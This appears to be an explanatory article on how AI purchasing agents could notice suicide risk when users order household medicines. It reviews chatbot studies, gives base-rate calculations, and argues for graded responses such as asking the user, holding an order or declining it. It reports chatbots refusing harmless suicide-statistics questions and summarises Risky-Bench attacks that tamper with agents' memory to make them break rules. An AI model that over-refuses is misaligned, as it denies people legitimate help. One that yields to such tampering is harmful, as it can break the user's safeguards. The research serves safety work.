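*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a small study of psychiatric intake interviews, reports that an AI interviewer identified a safety concern in nine of ten runs, while clinicians did so in three of six sessions. But in six of the ten runs, the AI changed the subject without acknowledging something worrying that the simulated patient had disclosed. A clinician who got a similarly evasive answer stayed with the topic for six turns. For a purchasing agent, failing to follow up is more serious than failing to notice, because an ambiguous remark becomes useful evidence only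 when somebody asks about it.

Chatbots also do worse when people are indirect. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that models tended to respond well to direct statements but missed the significance of indirect or factual questions from someone in crisis. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a study of delusions, models scored 1.55 for offering safety interventions when the signs were implicit and 2.89 when explicit. The remark about hopelessness in the household medicines example is implicit.

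Risk is also harder to recognise in long conversations, because patterns take time to emerge. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. They also describe November 2025 tests in which Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found that four leading chatbots handled single explicit messages better than before but missed warning signs that built up gradually. Those models are now more than a year old. In October 2026, however, the group called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

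More reasoning may not solve the problem. Axios reported in 2025 that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company said applied safety guidelines more consistently. In K-Bench, increasing a model's reasoning did not improve performance on average, although telling weaker models to act more like a therapist helped some of them.

Software can also overreact. In a 2025 RAND study that the primer describes, three chatbots were largely consistent on questions at the extremes of risk but varied on those in between. Gemini declined to answer even a basic question about national suicide statistics, and ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) also found large differences between chatbots. GPT-5 models directly answered 30 suicide-related questions between 54% and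 68% of the time on average, while Ash, a mental-health chatbot, did so 11% of the time. Neither study directly measured risk detection, and a chatbot that refused every question containing the word "suicide" would look cautious in both without being able to tell who is at risk.

### How many flags would be right

A developer needs to know how many people at risk the agent would catch, how many others it would flag by mistake, and how common risk is among the people it checks. In symbols:

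share of flags that are right = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here, s is the proportion of at-risk buyers the detector catches, f is the proportion of other buyers it wrongly flags, and p is the proportion of buyers who are at risk. The table shows how a detector with s = 80% and f = 1% would perform on two separate groups of orders. All the figures are invented.

| | All orders | Orders after an explicit statement |
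|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Buyers at risk | 100 | 200 |
| At risk and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| At risk and missed | 20 | 40 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 9,999 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.8% | 62% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. Most of its flags in the first column are wrong because buyers at risk are so rare that the 1% of other buyers it wrongly flags vastly outnumber them. For half the flags in that column to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 12,500 buyers who are not at risk.

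The second column is probably too optimistic. Everyone in it has written something explicit about suicide, so the people who are not at risk look much more like those who are, and the detector would presumably make more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the people not at risk instead of 1%, it would raise 980 false alarms, and only 14% of its flags would be right. That is still about 18 times the share in the first column.

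Flagging can be worthwhile even when few flags are correct. With the values from the earlier calculation of when a refusal is worthwhile, refusing after a flag with a 0.8% chance of being right would be justified if about one refusal in 140 kept the goods from the buyer. But the agent would also wrongly flag roughly 125 people for each one it flagged correctly, so its response has to be one those people can easily tolerate.

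The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports a rough estimate by OpenAI from 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own detection methods, and far fewer people would use an order to harm themselves.

If the invented detector checked all 800 million users every week, it would correctly flag 960,000 of these people and wrongly flag about 8 million others. Human reviewers could not sort through so many. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that already could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. An agent would raise far fewer false alarms if it checked for risk only when someone ordered a relevant product, and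 fewer still if it also required an explicit statement, but each condition would make it miss more people.

### What tests of shopping agents measure

Researchers have begun to test the safety of shopping agents, but for dangers other than suicide. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes 48 questions with a hidden product hazard, such as a metal container that someone might put in a microwave. An agent passed if it noticed the hazard and responded with suitable care. Human experts passed 77% of the time, while the best AI system, ChatGPT's Deep Research, passed 38%. GPT-5 scored 37% and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. Today's models would very likely do better, but the test doesn't cover the buyer's state of mind.

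*Risky-Bench* asks whether agents break rules while they order food, help in shops and book travel. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Risky-Bench*, list 15 rules, although two of them appear twice, which leaves 13. They fall into three groups:

- Social norms: the agent must not insult, threaten or discriminate against anyone.
- Resisting malicious users: it must not help to obtain illegal goods, organise fake reviews, reveal its internal workings, look up other people's records or pay from someone else's account.
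- Protecting the user: it must not pay without final confirmation, recommend unsuitable products, share or request unnecessary private information, pass on unverified links, or order food or medicine containing something the user is known to be allergic to.

The researchers tested seven agents on 750 tasks in which someone tried to make the agent break a rule, for example by tampering with its memory or the information it received. These attempts succeeded between 25% and 60% of the time, depending on the agent. The figures don't measure how often agents break rules on an ordinary shopping trip, when no one is deliberately interfering with them.

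None of the rules mentions distress, but the one about allergies is similar in that something the agent knows about the user makes an otherwise ordinary order dangerous. Allergies are much easier to handle, because a user can state one in a few words and it rarely changes from one day to the next. A test of how agents respond to distress could still use Zheng and colleagues' method. They also found that adding the rules to an agent's instructions reduced violations prompted by users' requests from 20.3% to 4.6%, which suggests that a written rule about distress might have some effect.

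The closest existing test measures whether an agent can use what it knows about a person to judge a request. In *PSG-Agent*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built about 2,900 artificial cases in which the same request could be safe for one user and unsafe for another, depending on their health, mood or circumstances. GPT-4o caught 24.8% of the unsafe requests when given only the request, and 24.6% when also given the user's chat history. The model didn't use the clues about the user that the history contained.

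Performance improved when Wu and colleagues made the software write a profile of the user first and then judge the request against it. That system caught 61.6% of unsafe requests, and 93.9% of its refusals were correct. An agent may therefore need an explicit step to consider what the user said earlier, although GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do this without prompting. The profile was also least reliable on personality and emotional state, which matter most here. Its accuracy on these averaged 61%, compared with 89% for health and psychological conditions.

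The 93.9% precision would be far lower on real orders, because refusal was the right answer in nearly half the test cases, a much higher share than among real orders. The published figures imply that the system wrongly refused about 3.7% of safe requests. If 100 of a million orders came from buyers at risk, the same system would flag 62 of those orders and about 37,000 others, so only about one flag in 600 would be right.

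Two other studies show that personal information can make an agent less helpful with harmless tasks or less cautious about risky ones. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave agents 176 tasks with no biography of the user, with a short biography, or with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." On harmless tasks, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 62% with no biography to 56% with one and 52% with the added sentence. Most of the drop came from having any biography, and the effect of the extra sentence was not statistically reliable for every model. Still, critics of paternalism worry about this kind of worse service for people with a psychiatric history. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), remembered personal details made models less cautious about a risky request because the details seemed to explain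 it.

None of these studies reports how often an agent connects a user's earlier distress with a later order, and no published test appears to do so. K-Bench includes distress but no orders, while ShoppingComp and Risky-Bench include orders from users who show no distress. The main results of *PSG-Agent* combine eight kinds of situation, from finance to daily life.

### How the signal gets lost between systems

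In the household medicines example, one model reads both the remark and the order, but many products divide the work. A general assistant may talk to the user and then send a short instruction to a separate shopping tool, which searches and fills the basket. If the instruction mentions only the medicines, the tool has no more information than a shop would.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) predicts that shoppers will give an agent a short prompt and leave it to search, compare and buy with little supervision. A short prompt leaves out nearly everything a listener might have noticed. A repeat order can go through with no conversation, and somebody who confides in one company's assistant may shop with another's.

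The same loss can occur within a single product when a new conversation starts without the content of the old one. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company was researching how ChatGPT could respond appropriately when a user expresses suicidal intent in one conversation and later starts another. It also says the company's classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. In 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which carry relevant context forward. Mental-health professionals advised on when ChatGPT should create a summary and how long the model should consider it. The summaries would help with purchases only if the part of the system that places orders also received them or an instruction based on them.

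Losses at each step compound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant detects 90% of worrying remarks and passes 80% of those to the shopping tool, which takes account of 80% of what it receives. The system as a whole would then act on only 58% of the remarks. A developer could avoid much of this loss by having the system that has read the conversation check for risk before it passes anything on. The shopping tool would then need only an instruction to wait.

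### A test that joins distress to an order

Researchers could build the missing test from existing parts. Simulated users would talk to an agent and later ask it to buy something, and the researchers would change one feature at a time:

- What the user said earlier: nothing unusual, an ambiguous remark, an explicit statement of intent, or a similar statement about a friend or a character in a story.
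- What the user orders: household medicines, or something irrelevant such as dinner.
- When the order comes: in the same conversation, in a new one the next day, or automatically under standing permission.
- How the product works: one model does everything, or a separate tool places the order.

Comparing otherwise identical cases would show whether the agent had connected the remark with the order. An agent that also delayed a dinner order would be reacting to distress in general, and one that hesitated over household medicines whatever the user had said would be reacting to the product. If an agent responded well in a single conversation but not through a separate tool, information about the remark would have been lost between the two. The researchers should also include carers and people with chronic pain, whose remarks and orders are easy to misread.

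Tests of purchasing agents would have to score more than whether the agent placed the order. An agent might notice a remark that suggests suicide risk and say nothing, ask about it and then ignore the answer, or refuse the order without offering any help. Clinicians could judge a sample of the conversations, and the results should show where they disagreed, not just the majority vote.

The test would need far more ordinary conversations than worrying ones. K-Bench has 40 conversations with no risk in them, and an agent that wrongly flagged 7% of ordinary users would have about a 5% chance of getting through them all without a false alarm. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, researchers would need about 9,500 ordinary conversations. Simulated users make that number affordable, but they can't show how real people in distress talk when they also need to shop.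 To learn that, a developer would need real conversations from users who had agreed to take part, with clinicians ready to help anyone who turned out to be at risk.

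## Which responses to a risky order the evidence supports

An agent that notices a possible risk can do many things short of refusing the order. The table lists nine responses, roughly from least to most intrusive, with the most closely related evidence for each.

| Response | Nearest evidence | How strong it is | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the order | Most overdose patients at one English hospital used medicine already at home | Fair evidence that refusals would miss many people, none that filling is safe | None |
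| Apply the ordinary retail limit to the whole order | Pack-size laws | Moderate, for a modest benefit | Small, and the same for every buyer |
| Stop suggesting related goods | Allegations in *Scott* | Very weak | Almost none |
| Ask directly and kindly | Studies of whether asking does harm | Good on safety, indirect on benefit | Brief awkwardness, more if it happens often |
| Offer human help | Randomised trials of helpline messages | Mixed on use of helplines, none on deaths | Small |
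| Delay | Interviews about the time before an attempt | Moderate for brief crises, weak for planned attempts | A late delivery, or a night in pain |
| Hand the purchase back to the user | Shops where customers had to ask for a product | Weak and conflicting | Small for most people, large for the housebound |
| Decline | Bans and barriers that covered everyone | Good for a whole country, weak for one seller | Going without, or the trouble of shopping elsewhere |
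| Contact someone chosen in advance | None on outcomes | Untested | A loss of privacy that nobody can undo |

### When a response is worth its cost

The earlier rule for holding back an order applies to every response. If P is the chance of suicidal intent, B the benefit if the risk is real and C the cost if it isn't, the agent should act when:

P × B > (1 − P) × C

This is the same as acting when P is above C ÷ (B + C). Each response has its own B and C, so each has its own threshold. The values below are invented, and one unit is the awkwardness of one unnecessary question.

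| Response | B | C | Act when P is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Hold overnight, other sellers hard to reach | 300 | 10 | 3.2% |
| Hold overnight, other sellers easy to reach | 60 | 4.4 | 6.8% |
| Decline, other sellers hard to reach | 500 | 50 | 9.1% |
| Decline, other sellers easy to reach | 100 | 18 | 15% |

Of the possible responses, asking the user a question requires the least certainty that an order is risky, because asking by mistake does little harm. A question also works the same way whether or not another shop sells the goods.

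The rows for sellers that are easy to reach assume that only one hold or refusal in five keeps the goods from the buyer. This reduces B by four-fifths. C falls by less because the annoyance (10 of the 50 units for a refusal) remains, so the threshold rises.

The answer to a question also changes P. Suppose P is 1% before the agent asks, 60% of people at risk say so, and 2% of other people give an answer that sounds worrying. A worrying answer then raises P to about 23%, which is high enough to justify declining in every row of the table, while a reassuring one lowers it to about 0.4%, which is too low to justify even another question.

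The table compares each response with simply filling the order. If the agent has already asked a question and offered help, a refusal is justified only if its added benefit outweighs its added drawbacks.

### Limits and suggestions

Two of the responses need no judgement about the buyer. The first is to apply the ordinary retail limit to everything in a single user request. Britain's medicines regulator recommends a limit on each transaction as well as on each pack, according to *Paracetamol self-poisoning* (Casey, Geulayov and colleagues, 2020). That guidance is for shops, which can check only their own sales. An agent may fill one request from several retailers, so only its developer can apply the limit to the whole request.

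An agent should also follow rules about who may buy a medicine and where. Casey and colleagues cite an evaluation of a Danish law that allowed only adults to buy paracetamol, which found that poisonings with that type of painkiller fell by 17% among 10- to 17-year-olds. In Sweden, paracetamol poisonings had been declining, but rose by more than 40% between 2009 and 2013 after shops other than pharmacies began to sell the drug, and the country returned to pharmacy-only sales in 2015. Neither figure measures deaths, and the Swedish one has no comparison country, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't treat an age check as a formality for the agent to complete on the user's behalf.

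The second response is to stop suggesting related goods. According to Whitener, the families in *Scott* alleged that Amazon routinely emailed reminders advertising the products to customers who had looked at them, in addition to the recommendations on its website. No study has tested whether such prompts add to the risk, but turning off suggestions and reminders barely inconveniences an ordinary user, so even weak evidence is enough to justify it.

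### Asking about suicide

Researchers have repeatedly looked for evidence that asking about suicide puts the idea into someone's head, as many people fear, and have not found it. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) combined 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental-health research, describes another meta-analysis in which taking part in research that asks about suicide was often beneficial, particularly for adolescents. Asking seems safe for younger children too. The Mental Elf's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* covers a 2026 study of repeated screening, which included children who had never reported such thoughts.

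A few people can react badly to a question even when it does no harm on average. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, repeated questions did not make suicidal thoughts more severe overall, but a few participants gave negative feedback. People in these studies had also usually agreed to answer questions about their mental health, whereas someone buying groceries has not and may find the same question intrusive.

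Asking about suicidality is useful because people often don't volunteer the information. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* reports that software judged how much support people needed from their written answers significantly better when an explicit question about suicidality was added. The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the therapists whose ratings served as the standard had just assessed the same people for self-harm and suicidality.

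A direct and kind question refers to what the user said and uses the word "suicide". For example, the agent might write that the user sounded hopeless earlier and ask whether they are having thoughts of suicide. "Is everything OK with your order?" would be easier to answer, but the agent would learn much less from the answer.

### What a helpline message achieves

The most relevant trial is *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock. It took place on Koko, an app where people describe stressful situations to other users. The trial included 1,580 users whose posts had been classified as signs of a crisis by the app's software, sometimes with human moderators. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The app also asked roughly half of them, chosen at random, how likely they were to use the list. Only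 21.8% of those asked answered "very likely", and the rest could then read short messages about common worries.

The most common reasons for not using a service were "I just want to chat" (53.1%) and not wanting the police to come (42.5%). On the second point, the app told users that fewer than 1% of contacts lead to an emergency visit.

Only 41% of users answered the follow-up several hours later. Among those who did, 48.9% of the group with the additional messages said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used a service, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one more person using a service for every 23 in the message group. One of the three researchers co-founded Koko.

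A Dutch trial did not repeat this success. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting the national helpline. Some received a message tailored to their own reason for not calling, and others received general advice. At the end, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message and 35.7% of those who got general advice used a direct link to the helpline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored-message group did say they were more likely to make contact later.

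Before the trial, fewer than 10% of people who completed the same online self-test went on to the page about contacting the helpline. The rate was higher in both trial groups, which might mean that a prominent button matters more than careful wording, but the trial didn't test this, and its participants were volunteers.

Passive notices seem to achieve less. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) found no sign that the notices did harm and no measurable change in what people searched for next, but they could not see who had called a helpline. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, many people engaged with an advert offering help that appeared below the standard helpline banner, which suggests that the banner alone leaves some needs unmet. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*,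 participants found a smartphone prompt easy to use but seldom used the crisis services it offered.

Showing a helpline is therefore worth doing because it is easy and apparently harmless, but an agent shouldn't assume that this has dealt with the risk. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that ending a conversation and displaying a crisis number isn't necessarily adequate support by clinical standards. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which one helper connects the person directly to the next. According to the primer, no AI company was known to do this for users at risk of suicide as of February 2026. An agent that can place orders and book travel could presumably offer to start the call and keep the conversation open while the user waits.

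Some people who reach a helpline go on to longer-term help. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* includes an American study of 376 callers. In that study, 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers whom the helpline had referred to mental-health care later used it.

### How long a delay would need to be

The case for briefly delaying a risky order rests largely on accounts from people who survived a suicide attempt. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients at an Austrian hospital within three days of an attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. For 74.4%, the final decision came no more than ten minutes before the attempt.

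Other studies give similar results. Means Matter's *When?* cites research in which 24% of people who nearly died in an attempt had acted within five minutes of deciding, and another 47% within an hour. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, found that the whole process took a median of 30 minutes among people in India who had attempted suicide. Brand and colleagues report that in earlier interviews, most patients who had taken paracetamol overdoses had thought about it only very briefly beforehand.

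Suicidal feelings also rise and fall quickly in people who are not about to make an attempt. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days, sometimes questioning them every ten minutes for an hour. The average period of elevated suicidal desire was 1.4 hours when measured with these frequent questions, according to Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023), and 9.5 hours when measured with less frequent ones. An overnight hold would outlast most such periods on either estimate.

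But some people think about suicide for much longer before an attempt. A smaller cluster of Deisenhammer's patients had been thinking about it for at least a day, and those who took longer than ten minutes had stronger suicidal intent. About a quarter of Kattimani's group took more than two hours. ScienceAlert describes a study in which people who had attempted suicide had tended to think about it for either less than five minutes or more than three hours. A British student interviewed for *The Impact of Attempted Suicide on Young Adults* described attempts that followed months of build-up.

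The four deaths in the Washington case fit the second pattern better. They occurred three days to about ten weeks after the order or delivery. Four deaths can't show what is typical, especially as everyone in the case had to wait for a parcel, but a one-night hold would have ended before any of these deaths.

People who order through a purchasing agent may more often belong to this second group. Someone who acts within ten minutes of a first thought will probably use whatever is in the house. Brand and colleagues expected people who buy medicine for an overdose to have thought about it for longer, which would fit their higher suicidal intent. Interviews about impulsive attempts are therefore less informative about online orders than they seem.

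The value of holding an order overnight also depends on delivery time. A two-day delivery already takes longer than most brief crises last, so the hold adds little useful delay, but it gives the user a chance to decide in the morning that they don't want the goods in the house. The agent must therefore ask again before buying. If it simply places the order in the morning, the goods will still arrive and could be there during the next crisis. The delay itself matters much more when delivery takes half an hour.

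A longer delay might protect more people. Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues note in *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (2011) that some US states require a waiting period before a gun purchase, and that the risk of suicide with a gun falls steeply after the first week following purchase. But waiting a week for household medicines would be a serious burden, and most people would probably go to another shop.

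For people who plan over days or weeks, contact with other people probably helps more than a delay. Kattimani's slower group were more likely to have seen a health professional recently. In the Austrian study, 63 of the 82 patients had contact with someone before the attempt, and 16 of those 63 had told that person they wanted to die.

### Handing back, declining and contacting someone

When an agent hands a purchase back, it leaves the item out of the basket and lets the user decide whether to buy it themselves. This respects an adult's choice and adds a little friction. The closest evidence comes from keeping products behind the counter, which looked promising in Hong Kong but showed no benefit in the longer Taiwanese study. Handing the purchase back is reasonable when the user won't answer a question and the order still seems risky. If the user has plainly stated suicidal intent, directing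 them to a checkout page would be inappropriate.

The best evidence for declining risky orders comes from national restrictions that covered every seller, so a single agent should refuse only when there are strong signs of risk, and should never refuse without also offering help.

An agent needs the user's agreement in advance to alert someone else, as with OpenAI's Trusted Contact. No published results show whether such alerts prevent attempts. The Austrian interviews make the idea plausible, since most of the patients' contacts before the attempt were with partners, relatives or friends. The person alerted needs to know that the user may be struggling, but not what they tried to buy.

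### Three orders

Suppose a user writes that they intend to die by suicide and asks for household medicines twenty minutes later. If P is 30% and other sellers are easy to reach, the benefit of declining under the rule is 30 and the harm is 12.6, so the agent should decline.

If only one refusal in 20 stopped the user from getting the goods, the figures would be 7.5 and 8.4, slightly in favour of filling the order. A developer could still decline, arguing that a right to be left alone doesn't oblige anyone to supply the means. The agent should also ask whether the user is safe now, offer to connect them to a crisis line, and encourage them to ask someone they trust to look after any medicines in the house.

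In the example that began with a remark about hopelessness, the user asks for the household medicines an hour later. If P is 1%, asking a question is worthwhile (2 against 0.99) but holding or declining the order isn't, so the agent should ask. If the user says they are thinking about suicide, the case is much like the first one. If they say they had a miserable day at work and the cupboard is empty, the agent should fill the order within the usual limits.

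Some people will deny a risk that is real. In the Koko trial, about a third of the flagged users said they were not in crisis or had been writing about someone else. Yet 40.7% of those who told the app it had made a mistake and answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. The agent can't settle whether the risk is real by repeating its question, but it can mention where to find help and let the user return to the subject later.

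Suppose the exhausted carer from the earlier example has her agent buy the same medicines for her father every month. The schedule completely explains the order, so P may be only 0.2%, which is too low to justify questioning the purchase. Refusing would also do much more harm than in the other cases. If C were 500 instead of 50, declining would be justified only if P were above 50%, even with no other seller nearby.

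When an exhausted caregiver places a routine order for her father's medicines, the agent should send it on time and separately ask how she is coping and whether anyone could share the work. If the order suddenly changes, the agent should look at it again, since the routine would no longer explain it. If she says plainly that she intends to die, the agent should help her find a relative or pharmacist who could take over the supply, because her father would still need his medicines.

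### Explaining a restriction and ending it

An agent that declines or delays an order should give the real reason in general terms. It could say that it is worried because of what the user said earlier, won't order this item for now, and would like to help them talk to someone. It shouldn't explain how the item could cause harm, mention amounts, or compare it with other products. Honesty doesn't require those details, and some of them could be dangerous.

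If the agent pretends that the item is out of stock, the user could discover the lie on the shop's website and would then have little reason to trust the agent's offer of help. If several people share the account, the agent should explain its decision in the conversation with the user, not in an order notification.

The restriction should cover only the goods that caused concern, and the agent should tell the user when it will review the restriction. If the concern came from an ambiguous remark, the agent lifts the restriction as soon as the user gives a reassuring answer. After an overnight hold, the agent asks again in the morning and buys the item if the user still wants it and gives no further cause for worry.

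A plain statement of suicidal intent is harder to handle, because the crisis may return and no study shows how long a restriction should last. The agent might reasonably check in the next day, keep declining the order for a few weeks unless the user can show that the worry has passed, and then let the restriction expire if nothing new has happened. It should also pause any standing order for the same item during that time and tell the user. The user should be able to ask a person at the company to review the decision, particularly if they need the medicine for pain or for somebody else.
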